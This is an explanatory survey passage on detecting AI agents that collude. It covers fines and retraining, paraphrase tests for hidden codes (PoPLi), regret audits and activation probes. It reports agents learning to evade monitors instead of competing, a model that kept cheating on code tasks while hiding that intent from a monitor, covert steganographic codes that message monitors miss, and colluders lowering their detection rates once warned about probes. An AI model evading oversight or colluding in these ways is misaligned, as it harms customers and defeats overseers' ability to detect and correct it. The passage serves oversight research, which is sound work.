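A suspended bridge player loses something they value and remembers it. In the Cournot experiment, the Controller fined agents by subtracting a number from their simulated profit and reporting the fine in the next prompt. The fines influenced the agents because the prompt had told them to maximise profit. The models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stayed the same and each run began with fresh agents, so fines from one run had no effect on the agents in the next.

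Retraining can make a penalty's effect last. Idowu and colleagues report an experiment in which Chica and colleagues added a penalty to the learning rule of Q-learning programs, applied whenever their prices exceeded the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose training language models in a similar way, using the institution's warnings and fines as the training signal.

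An operator can also restrict or remove an agent, for example by taking away its memory or barring it from the market. This protects customers whether or not the agent learns anything. However, the owner can change the model slightly and enter it under another name, so a ban works only if the operator can recognise the agent when it returns. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* calls for standard agent identities and model registries, which would help.

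Who can impose such measures depends on where the agents interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish agents that belong to one organisation, agents on a shared platform with common rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. The Controller's fines would suit a shared platform that handles its members' payments, but nobody could deduct them on the open internet.

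A fine on the company that runs the agent is closest to an ordinary legal penalty. The company can weigh the fine against its profits, and it chooses the model and the instructions the model receives. It may be the only party with both the motive and the ability to prevent the next offence. But the fine affects the agent only if the company responds to it, and a fine is hard to justify if the company had no practical way to foresee the collusion.

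Retraining can also teach agents to evade the monitor instead of competing. Suppose developers reward each agent with its profit, minus a fine *F* whenever a monitor flags it. In the Cournot market, two firms that divide the products earn $1,800 each. If the monitor checks only HHI and CV, it flags them, and a fine of $1,800 leaves them with nothing. Competing earns them $1,444 each. But if each sells 30 units of both products, they earn $1,500 each and the monitor doesn't flag them. Training will favour this outcome over competition if the agents find it, although customers still pay $70. The agents need not intend to deceive anyone, because the reward doesn't distinguish between ending the collusion and evading the monitor.

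Whether pricing agents learn to evade a penalty depends on which strategies they try. Tran and Yu's agents never learned to wage a costly price war that would have been profitable overall, because they hardly ever tried one. Evasion that is close to an agent's usual behaviour is therefore more dangerous than elaborate evasion. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez describe an easy form of evasion that required no retraining. When an overseer imposed a price cap, GPT-5.4 mini set its prices just below the cap and kept them above the competitive level.

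Penalising an agent's written reasoning can also hide misconduct without stopping it. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model against a monitor that penalised any stated intention to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Developers who train against one monitor therefore need a second whose results they don't use, either in training or to keep adjusting the agent until it passes.

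## Putting an outsider in the partner's seat: behavioural tests for hidden codes

Tran and Yu tested whether one seller's program enforced a high price by forcing the other program to cut its price and watching the response. An overseer can similarly test for hidden codes by rewording an agent's message without changing its meaning. The rewording shouldn't affect how an ordinary reader acts, so a reader that acts differently was probably relying on the wording itself.

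*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes a test for hidden codes. It compares the suspected partner with an outsider, an agent that has the same public information but not the private convention. Both read the original message and a reworded one. If only the partner responds differently to the two versions, the original wording probably carried something that only the partner could read.

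### The limits of reading messages

Two agents who share a secret can, in principle, exchange coded messages that occur exactly as often as innocent ones. A monitor that reads only the messages then has nothing to go on, however capable it is. Denamganaï gives the general limit. If such a monitor has to tell a coded message from an innocent one, its AUROC is at most

½ + √(*ε* ÷ 2),

where *ε* is the relative entropy between coded and innocent messages, a measure of how differently the two kinds are distributed. If *ε* is 0.02, the AUROC can't exceed 0.6. If the distributions are identical, *ε* is 0 and the monitor is guessing.

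This limit applies to a single message. Over 50 independent messages, the total *ε* in the example would be 1, and the formula would no longer rule out perfect detection. A long record therefore helps detect a slightly imperfect code, but not a perfect one.

Monitors also miss exchanges that are far from perfectly disguised. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), language-model agents used clues in ordinary public discussion to find willing partners, and monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these exchanges.

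### Signalling without a listener

Researchers studying how programs invent languages had already met a related problem. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguished positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes another agent's behaviour. They trained pairs of agents on simple games in which the agents could also message each other. Some agents' messages predicted the sender's next move, but the other agent ignored them. These messages looked like communication but were a by-product of the task and the agents' design.

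A monitor that looks for correlations between messages and the sender's plans could therefore flag a pair in which the receiver ignores the messages. Correlating messages with the receiver's actions can instead miss a pair that does communicate. In an example from Lowe and colleagues, one agent always truthfully announces its next move and the other chooses the best reply, but the payoffs change at random every round. Over many rounds, the second agent makes each move equally often after each announcement, so the correlation is zero even though the agent relies on the announcement every time. Simple correlations miss encrypted signals in bridge for the same reason.

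The remedy is to hold everything else in the round fixed and change only the message. Lowe and colleagues call the resulting effect on the partner's action the causal influence of communication. It shows whether the partner responds to messages, but not whether it is using a code, since anyone who understands plain language will respond to a useful message. To test for a code, the experimenter has to separate wording from meaning and compare the partner with somebody who doesn't know the code.

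### Measuring the gap

Suppose a seller can lower, hold or raise its price. An overseer repeatedly asks the partner and the outsider for their next price, sometimes with the original message and sometimes with a paraphrase. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Listener | Message | Lower | Hold | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | Original | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Partner | Reworded | 60% | 30% | 10% |
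| Outsider | Original | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Outsider | Reworded | 15% | 30% | 55% |

Denamganaï measures each listener's reaction by the total variation distance between its two rows. For distributions *p* and *q* over the possible actions *a*, this is

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|.

The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no action in common. The partner's distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.5, so half of its choices would have to change to turn one row into the other. The outsider's distance is ½ × (0.05 + 0 + 0.05) = 0.05.

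Partner-Outsider Positive Listening, or PoPLi, is the partner's average distance minus the outsider's, here 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. The outsider prefers to raise its price and the partner prefers to hold, but this difference doesn't matter because each distance compares a listener only with itself.

If the speaker had openly stated in the original message that it would hold its price, both listeners might have acted on that. A faithful paraphrase keeps the statement, so neither listener should react differently when the paraphrase replaces the original. If the paraphrase accidentally makes the message sound gloomier, both may react, and subtracting one listener's reaction from the other's removes much of the error.

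### Replaying the market

Denamganaï tested the measure in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all run by the language model DeepSeek v4-flash. Each unit was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer. A market lasted ten hours, and each seller could send the others one public message an hour.

The experiment had five conditions, with ten markets in each. In one, nobody colluded. In the other four, two sellers, A and B, had private instructions that made their bonus depend on their combined profit. A sent neutral messages in one of these four and openly stated what it would do with its price in another. In the remaining two, B's instructions also contained a code in which the first letter of A's message signalled whether B should hold or lower its price. In one of those two, A also stated a pricing intention that agreed with the code in some hours and contradicted it in others.

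A script wrote A's messages. For the neutral messages, it used eight short remarks about the market, each in two versions with the same meaning but different first letters, and chose between the versions at random. The public meaning of a remark therefore gave B no clue to the coded instruction.

The overseer can apply the test without running the market again. It takes the prompt that B received in a particular hour, edits A's message and asks a fresh copy of the model for its next price. To create the outsider, it deletes B's private instructions, memory and notes from the prompt. Removing the notes is essential, because B's notes mentioned the code in all 40 of the coded turns that Denamganaï first sampled.

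The test sampled 40 of the 90 usable turns in each condition. For each sampled turn, each listener gave two sets of five replies to the original message, five replies to the paraphrase and two replies to each of four other messages that A might have sent.

The second set of replies to the original message corrects for noise. If a listener ignores the message and tosses a coin to choose between holding and lowering, two sets of five replies to the same message will differ by an average distance of about 0.25. For a listener that always holds, the distance will be 0. Comparing the two listeners' raw distances would make the one that tosses a coin look like a partner in a code. Denamganaï therefore takes each listener's distance under the paraphrase and subtracts the distance between its two sets of replies to the original message. The result can be slightly negative.

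The outsider's replies to A's other possible messages show whether it uses A's messages at all. Without them, an outsider that ignored every message would look the same as one that couldn't read the code.

### Results of the test

| Condition | PoPLi (95% interval) | Flagged from A's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
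| Joint bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, open intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Code alone | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Code, open intention agrees | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code, open intention contradicts | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | Same markets as above | Same markets as above |

The gap was large whenever B had a code and near zero otherwise. In the first run of the code-alone condition, the partner's corrected distance was 0.615 and the outsider's was 0.000.

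The checks on the procedure were mostly reassuring. When unedited prompts were replayed, the most common reply matched B's original action in 84% of turns in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones. The paraphrases changed the first letter in 236 of 240 cases. A model classified 231 of the 240 as keeping the original meaning, but this is weaker evidence because the same model had written them. In validation, it correctly identified only 81% of pairs with the same meaning.

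The outsider is a more serious weakness. 89% of its replies to unedited messages were classed as price rises, so it had little room to show a reaction. Denamganaï therefore repeated the analysis, comparing each reply with the listener's own typical price instead of B's previous one. The gaps were then between 0.39 and 0.64 with a code and between −0.05 and 0.05 without one, so the outsider's higher prices don't explain the result.

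But the outsider didn't respond much to plain language either. When A openly stated an intention, the outsider's distance from its average behaviour was only 0.05, or 0.14 by the alternative method. Both intervals excluded zero, so it wasn't ignoring A entirely. An outsider that clearly acted on A's open statements, and still didn't react to rewording, would be a much more convincing control. This may be hard to arrange in a market, because a seller can understand a competitor's statement without believing it.

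The results are also of little use for estimating how often the test would flag an innocent pair. Each figure combines 40 turns from ten markets, and a single market had only nine usable turns. Even at this size, the full test takes 1,840 replies from the model. In a group of 100 agents, any agent could be signalling to any other, so checking all 9,900 ordered pairs would take about 18 million replies. PoPLi looks better suited to checking pairs that somebody already suspects.

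### How the message monitors failed

For comparison, Denamganaï had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, read the messages and decide by majority vote over five attempts whether a market contained collusion. When it saw only A's messages, it answered "no" in all 50 markets. It could hardly have distinguished the code-alone condition from the one with a joint bonus and neutral messages, because the script generated A's messages the same way in both. It also missed the markets in which A openly said what it would do, perhaps because one seller announcing its own price doesn't sound like an agreement.

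When the monitor saw every seller's messages, it flagged 44 of the 50 markets, including nine of the ten with no collusion. It flagged 15 of the 20 markets with a code and 29 of the 30 without one, and it never named A and B as the pair.

Those nine flags are not obviously mistakes, because the sellers in these markets, apart from the scripted A, talked openly about price floors. "No collusion" here means only that nobody had instructed them to collude, and a competition authority would be concerned about rivals discussing minimum prices. The monitor failed to identify the hidden code, but its false-positive rate as a detector of price-fixing is unclear.

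### Being able to read a code and acting on it

The measure closest to PoPLi is the steganographic gap. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap using a Receiver that knows the code and a Sentinel that doesn't. Both attempt a task with and without the suspect text. The gap is the Receiver's improvement minus the Sentinel's, often divided by the Receiver's improvement to give a proportion.

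In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to use private codewords in its reasoning about a series of coin flips. The reasoning raised that model's accuracy by 52 percentage points but hardly helped a Sentinel that had never learned the codewords, so the gap was 0.92. The gap was 0.29 for a Sentinel that had learned some of them.

The steganographic gap measures whether the text contains something that one reader can use and another can't. PoPLi measures whether the partner uses it in its own work. The difference matters if the overseer wants to know who is colluding, because a positive gap could come from a message that the intended partner ignored. But the gap can also detect codes that survive paraphrasing, if the hidden information is relevant to the task the overseer picks.

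Paraphrasing can leave a hidden code intact or change the meaning of the text. Anwar and colleagues trained models to hide one fact in summaries of loan applications in six ways, then had another model rewrite the summaries. A mild rewrite left the fact wholly or largely readable in five of the six cases. A more aggressive rewrite disrupted more of the codes but damaged the content of 12–24% of the summaries, for example by turning annual expenses into monthly ones. In PoPLi, a code that survives the paraphrase makes the gap too small. A change of meaning can also distort the result if the partner and the outsider respond to it differently.

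### What PoPLi can't detect

If a code depends on what the speaker chooses to talk about, a faithful paraphrase preserves it. The partner behaves as before, so the gap is zero. Denamganaï proves this for a perfect paraphraser, so a better paraphrasing model couldn't fix the problem. The test also edits only the latest message and would miss a convention that depended on earlier ones.

These tests also cannot detect collusion that arises from incentives alone. In the condition with a joint bonus and neutral messages, A and B had a reason to keep prices high but no code for the paraphrase to disrupt. The same is true of the pricing programs that react to each other's prices without exchanging messages.

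Because the outsider is a copy of the partner's model, it can also interpret any convention that comes from their shared training, which would shrink the gap. Denamganaï proposes adding one outsider built on a different company's model and another that receives a summary of the pair's past exchanges. A larger gap with the different model would suggest that the convention came from training, and no gap with the summary would suggest that it came from the pair's shared history. These comparisons could help to identify an implicit understanding. The experiment did not test for one, because B followed a code as instructed and a script produced the signals.

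The colluders also didn't know about the test. Agents that expected an overseer to edit their messages might behave differently, so these results describe the easiest case.

Finally, a private code isn't necessarily collusion. Two delivery-scheduling agents with a harmless shorthand could have a high PoPLi. The experiment included no such pair, and future evaluations need to include some. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), a study of monitors that read models' internal states, included groups that coordinated honestly in private and agents that received instructions to collude but refused.

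*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) also combines internal states with a test of how much a private communication changes the receiver's bids. In simulated auctions, the method's AUROC was 0.993 when all the bidders used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. PoPLi needs much less access because it uses only the logged prompts and a copy of the model to replay them.

### The stranger at the bridge table

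Bridge has long made a similar comparison. Under Law 40C1, a player's partner must have no more reason than the opponents to expect a bluff, and the English Bridge Union judges general inferences by what a new partner could work out. PoPLi brings in an actual new partner and measures what it does.

Directors come close to this when they poll other players about a disputed bid. But they can't ask the original player to decide again without the partner's hesitation, because the player remembers the deal. A fresh copy of an AI agent has no memory beyond its prompt, so an overseer can rerun the same decision as often as necessary.

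The bridge rule covers far more than PoPLi does. A bid's meaning may depend on which suit a player names, and a private understanding about that choice is as illegal as one about the angle of a card. PoPLi would detect only a private understanding about wording.

Most bridge understandings are legal once disclosed, but PoPLi would still flag a disclosed code if the outsider's prompt didn't mention it. An overseer could fix this by giving the outsider every convention the pair had declared, in effect the pair's system card. Any remaining gap would then come from something the pair had left out, so the overseer could use it to enforce a disclosure rule.

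### Regret: how much better the agents could have done

EDGAR looks for cheating in bridge players' results rather than their signals, and regret audits take a similar approach to AI agents. Regret is the difference between what agents achieved and what they could have achieved with a better choice. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2026) uses it to audit teams of language models that are supposed to cooperate.

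Suppose agents A, B and C each have to choose a different job. The table gives the points each would earn for the team.

| | Build | Test | Review | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The best plan is for C to build, B to test and A to review, which scores 22 points. But A and B agree over a private channel that A will build, and they tell C that somebody has already claimed the review. C writes the documentation, and the team scores 7 + 7 + 2 = 16. Its overall regret is 22 − 16 = 6.

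Colosseum also calculates each agent's regret, which is how much it could have gained by changing only its own choice. A and B couldn't have gained anything, so their regret is 0. C could have earned 6 by taking the review, which was still free, so its regret is 4. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the suspected group minus the average inside it, here 4 − 0 = 4.

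These measures can miss part of the harm. If C had seen through the lie and taken the review, everyone's individual regret would be 0, and so would the coalition advantage. A would still have taken C's best job, gaining 2 points for itself while the team lost 2. The overall regret would include this loss, but an honest misunderstanding could produce the same figure. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compare each team with a control team that does the same task without a private channel.

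### What Colosseum found

The researchers tested 19 models, giving two agents in each team a private channel. In one version, they told the pair to maximise their joint reward. In the "unprompted" version, they omitted this instruction and described the private channel in the same neutral terms as the public one. A judge model scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

| | Unprompted | Told to maximise joint reward |
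|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage than the control | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The unprompted actions don't support Nakamura and colleagues' conclusion that most models have a propensity to collude when they get a secret channel. If the channel made no difference, 11 or more of the 19 models would still come out above zero about one time in three. In the paper's own significance test, coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31, but the 95% interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel didn't reliably change what the agents did. The judge scores did rise reliably, by an average of 0.51, so the channel evidently changed how the agents talked.

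One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a significant rise in coalition advantage when the researchers increased its runs from 10 to 50. But they had picked it for extra runs because its first results were high. Much like the Fantoni–Nunes investigators, they were testing a pattern partly on the data that had suggested it, and they rightly call the result exploratory.

Some of the suspicious talk also probably wasn't collusion. In one of the paper's examples of an unprompted private message, an agent claims a job that suits its skills and suggests avoiding duplicate work, as a good teammate should. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

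In the opposite mismatch, some agents planned to collude but then chose actions that didn't help them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". The researchers checked whether one such pair, using the model Kimi-K2, had chosen after the good options were gone, and found that better options had been available to it. A monitor that read only the conversation would have overestimated the harm.

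In a simulated hospital system, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of departments, which had fewer ways to affect the others. An overseer with limited resources should therefore watch the agents that control something everybody needs.

Nakamura and colleagues also tried a remedy that resembles bridge's disclosure rules. A monitor read the private channel of agents instructed to collude and reported any private deal on the public channel. Over 40 paired runs, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. This is good evidence for publishing private agreements, provided the monitor can find and understand the channel.

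In Colosseum, the researchers knew which agents might be colluding, as a bridge director knows which players are partners, and they had an exact formula for the team's success. An overseer may have neither in practice, and poor results could then come from collusion, a misunderstanding or a badly chosen objective.

### Regret audits of sellers

A regulator can calculate each seller's regret in a market, even though nobody can calculate a cooperative optimum that all the firms ought to pursue. In the earlier two-firm example, each firm charging the collusive price of $1.925 had a regret of $7.42, the extra profit it could have made by undercutting its rival. At the competitive price, its regret would have been zero. The calculation deliberately ignores retaliation, since a seller that persistently turns down easy profits may be doing so because it expects its rivals to retaliate.

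Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, use a stricter version called calibrated regret. For each price a seller charged, the auditor checks whether a different price would have earned more on the occasions when the seller charged it. A weaker test checks only whether one fixed price would have earned more throughout. The researchers show that two sellers can pass that weaker test while charging more than competitive prices for a substantial share of the time.

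The audit measures only the outcome, so a program that kept its price high would fail whether it did so out of habit or to avoid a price war.

An auditor also has to estimate what would have happened at prices the seller didn't charge. The original proposal, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), required sellers to give every possible price some chance of being used. Hartline and colleagues drop this requirement and assume the worst about untried prices, so a seller passes only if its regret would be low even under that assumption.

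*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) states that, with enough data, such a test will very probably pass sellers whose regret is below a chosen limit and fail those whose regret is more than twice that limit. There is no guarantee for sellers in between, and halving the limit requires about four times as much data.

The largest practical difficulty is that the regulator may not know the firm's costs. If each unit in the two-firm example had cost $1.53 to make instead of $1, charging $1.925 would have been the firm's best response to its rival, and its regret would have been zero. A regulator that accepted any cost up to $1.53 would therefore pass the collusive price. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with Q-learners, and recommend that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable for the industry.

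Even with accurate costs, auditing sellers one at a time may miss coordination between them. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated auctions in which regret audits did not distinguish coordinated bidders from honest ones whose bids were equally erratic.

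## NARCBench: looking for collusion inside the models

Bridge tribunals have had to infer what a pair was doing from the cards and the video. The operator of an AI agent can also record the numbers its model computes while producing each word. If two agents are secretly working together, these numbers may differ from an honest agent's even when their messages don't.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) presents NARCBench, a set of test scenarios, and HELIOS, a statistical framework for combining evidence from several agents. The paper's detectors, trained on committee discussions, picked out colluding players in a card game almost perfectly. Later work suggests that such detectors mostly respond to the instruction to collude.

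### How an activation probe works

At each layer, a language model represents the text it has processed so far as a list of numbers, called activations. In Qwen3-32B, one of the four models in the main tests, the list has 5,120 numbers. An activation probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property from these activations.

The training data came from committees of four agents choosing between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. In the colluding version of the liver case, two members had private instructions to push for the worse choice, which the hospital's largest benefactor wanted, and to present it as a medical judgement. The two planned in a private channel before three rounds of public discussion and a final vote. Rose and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios, from 17 fields, with and without collusion. Of the colluding runs, they kept the 36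 in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination.

The probe finds the direction in the space of activations that best separates colluders from honest members. An agent's score is then

*s* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … ,

where the *z*s are the agent's activations, rescaled to have the same average and spread, and the *d*s describe the direction. If there were only two activations and the direction was (0.8, 0.6), an agent at (2, 1) would score 2.2 and one at (−1, 0.5) would score −0.5. The first looks more like the colluders in the training data.

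As a check, the researchers trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed. The method therefore doesn't find differences where none exist, but the check doesn't show which difference between colluders and honest agents the main probe found.

### Finding a subgroup nobody has named

A monitor usually doesn't know which agents to suspect. Four agents can form 11 different colluding groups of two or more, and 20 agents can form over a million.

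With a single suspect, the natural measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspect is guilty divided by its probability if the suspect is innocent. Suppose honest agents' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and colluders' scores follow the same curve with mean 2. The likelihood ratio for a score *s* is then exp(2*s* − 2). A score of 2.5 is about 20 times as likely from a colluder as from an honest agent, and a score of 0.5 is only 0.37 times as likely. If the monitor knows both curves exactly, no test catches more colluders at the same false-positive rate than a threshold on this ratio.

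Suppose agents A, B, C and D score 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and exactly two of them may be colluding. If the scores are independent, the monitor can multiply the two agents' ratios for each pair.

| Suspected pair | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| A and B | 54.6 |
| A and C | 7.4 |
| A and D | 1.0 |
| B and C | 1.0 |
| B and D | 0.14 |
| C and D | 0.02 |

The generalised likelihood ratio takes the largest value, 54.6. This exaggerates the evidence because the monitor picked the pair after seeing the scores, so the monitor has to set its threshold by checking how high the maximum gets in honest groups. Averaging the six values instead gives 10.7, which is the correct ratio for the whole group if every pair is equally likely to be the guilty one.

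In practice, someone monitoring a group of agents doesn't know how many of their scores collusion raises, or by how much. Two of the HELIOS methods reflect different assumptions. Peak Suspicion uses the highest score, which suits collusion that shows up in one agent. Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which suits two equally affected colluders. If one group scores 3, 0, 0 and 0 and another scores 1.8, 1.8, 0 and 0, Peak Suspicion ranks the first as more suspicious (3 against 1.8), but Deception Split ranks the second higher (1.8 against 1.5).

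The same difficulty arises when combining scores over time. The highest score is most useful if agents collude rarely but obviously, while the average is better if they collude constantly but faintly. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in all these cases and doubt that one exists.

They therefore also tried three less principled methods. The Asymmetry Probe combines several measures of how unevenly the scores are spread. Sorted Concatenation trains a classifier on all four agents' activations, ordered by score. Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are.

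### From committees to a blackjack table

Without retraining the probes, the researchers tested them on six other kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting, and also on blackjack. In the colluding blackjack games, one player tracked the cards dealt to work out when the remaining cards favoured the players, and signalled this through table talk to a partner, who bet accordingly.

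Each pair invented its own code before play. In one game, a question meant that the partner should sit out the next hand, a plain statement meant a bet of $50, and an enthusiastic remark meant $250. In another, a complaint about the weather meant sitting out. There were 20 games with collusion and 20 without.

| Method (AUROC on blackjack) | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | DeepSeek 32B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
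| Sorted Concatenation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Activation Alignment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Peak Suspicion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Deception Split | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| *Best method on the other tasks* | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The best method for each model scored 0.99 to 1.00 on blackjack, but the researchers could identify it only after seeing the results. An operator would have to choose a method in advance, and every method scored 0.77 or less on at least one model.

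Monitors that read only the table talk did worse unless they were told what to look for. Qwen caught one of the 20 colluding games and flagged no honest ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 40 games. After an explanation of card counting, Claude caught 19 but also flagged nine honest games. When the researchers instead gave it examples from the committee discussions, which were the probes' training data, it caught 11 of 20 with no false positives. With examples of coded blackjack talk, it caught all 20, again with no false positives. So the table talk contained enough evidence to detect the collusion, and the probes' advantage was that they needed no examples of this kind of cheating.

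The probes also flagged pairs whose codes didn't work. The correlation between the partner's bets and the card count averaged 0.42 but ranged from −0.88 to 0.95. The researchers kept the games in which the pair tried to collude and failed. A test like Denamganaï's, which measures how the partner responds to messages, could miss some of these attempts.

Collusion was harder to detect in larger groups on the six non-blackjack tasks. When two of eight Qwen agents colluded instead of two of four, Peak Suspicion fell from 0.84 to 0.51, which is barely better than guessing. On blackjack, it stayed at 1.00. One likely reason for the drop is that the highest score among six honest agents tends to be higher than the highest among two.

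### Detecting collusion or detecting the instruction

The colluding blackjack players received private instructions that described them as secret members of a card-counting team and listed words that would get them caught. The honest players received instructions to keep the chat fun. A model's activations depend on everything it has processed, including its instructions, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting which set of instructions a player received.

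Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the wording and by keeping the collusion instruction out of the public prompts. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* describes a stricter test, in which some committee members received the colluders' instruction along with a note saying that they had decided to refuse. A probe built with the NARCBench method had an AUROC of 0.46 at distinguishing colluders from these refusers, no better than chance. A bridge tribunal that used such a detector would risk convicting a player who had turned down a proposal to cheat.

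Including refusers in the training data raised the figure to 1.00. But it dropped to 0.61 when the researchers deleted the instruction and the private messages from the agents' prompts and scored the same public messages again. The probe had mostly been relying on the deleted text, although part of the drop may have come from giving it unfamiliar input.

The probes could also score well on the committee task by detecting how agents voted. A rule that flagged any group in which an agent voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 without examining any activations. NARCBench's main committee test also scores the groups after the vote, so its perfect results there are weak evidence that the probes detect collusion. When the later study applied the original NARCBench probe before the vote, with a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught only 7% of attempts.

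Still, the activations seem to contain some information about the agent's own decision. In another experiment, every suspect received the same instruction and could choose whether to follow it. A probe trained to separate those who joined from those who refused achieved an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios. With the instruction deleted, it still separated the original colluders from the refusers with an AUROC of 0.73. But the probe was too weak to be a good detector. Even an improved version caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, and more training examples didn't help.

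The researchers also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995. This is good evidence that the probe detects more than the words of an instruction, though it may have been responding to some other trace of the training.

### Collusion that nobody requested

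To see whether the probes would work without an instruction, Rose and colleagues used an environment from Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two agents review each other's work over ten rounds. A bug limits the length of their messages, so neither can send enough of its work for the other to check. Some agents approve the work anyway. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive.

The NARCBench probes transferred only partly. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, but the other three methods were at chance.

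Claude found that an agent had put the coordination into words in only 2 of the 229 collusive episodes. Agents may therefore be able to collude without leaving anything for a message monitor to find. But an agent that approves work it can't check may just be careless, and two careless agents would approve each other's work without any convention. The researchers counted a round as collusive if at least one agent colluded, and acknowledge that they can't yet tell deliberate collusion from poor judgement. If many of the 229 cases were carelessness, a probe was correct not to flag them.

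The later study got a very different result on episodes that Shi and colleagues released. Its probe did no better than chance, but a classifier that counted words reached 0.89 because those agents discussed their collusion openly. Both findings can be correct, because Rose and colleagues generated new episodes and Claude judged only the agents' explanations of their verdicts and their later reflections.

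A second attempt, based on the Hugging Face incident, produced too little collusion to be informative. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution on the shared message board. The researchers also had to cut the Qwen probe from 5,120 numbers to 2,880 to fit another model, and there is no reason to expect the remaining numbers to mean the same thing in both models.

### Agents that know about the probe

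In a follow-up to NARCBench, Das and colleagues (2026) warned colluding agents that a monitor was examining their activations. As Rose and colleagues summarise it, the probes still ranked colluders above honest agents about as well as before, but the share of colluders caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

Suppose honest scores average 0 and colluders' scores average 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest agents and catches 75% of colluders. If a warning lowers every score by 1, the AUROC remains 0.98 because the scores stay in the same order, but the same threshold catches only 37% of colluders.

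*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reports a similar pattern. Its monitor caught 87% of collusion attempts normally, 71% when the agents were warned about it and 55% when the colluders were also told to evade it. False positives fell almost to zero, and lowering the threshold recovered much of the lost detection. But to find the right threshold, an operator needs scores from honest agents given the same warning. The colluders were also improvising, and the study didn't test agents trained against the probe, which might learn to evade it more thoroughly.

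### When agents exchange activations instead of words

Agents can also communicate without text. One model can send its activations directly to another, which processes them like an extra word in its input. *Beyond the Transcript* cites comparisons in which this method used 50–80% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) than text and ran three to seven times faster. Companies may therefore adopt it simply for speed and efficiency, and a supervisor would then have no conversation to read.

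The monitor in that study records each private state and links it to the receiver's next public action. It checks whether the state is unusual compared with honest exchanges, and whether it contains internal features that are rare or absent in them. It also checks whether the state shifts the receiver's behaviour in a harmful direction, by comparing the receiver's bids with those in a matched run where the state was blocked or replaced. The monitor learns only from honest exchanges, so it doesn't need examples of earlier codes.

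The researchers tested it in simulated auctions where a cartel tried to keep bids low. They had designed a fixed state in advance to make low bids more likely, and they told the receiver to expect a private state and infer its strategic intent. The agents didn't invent this convention, which raised the share of very low bids by 56 to 63 percentage points in three of the four model families.

The monitor's average AUROC was 0.993 with identical models and 0.854 with mixed models, where an adapter had to translate one model's activations for the other. Both averages include detection of collusion in open text, so they don't measure detection of the hidden channel alone.

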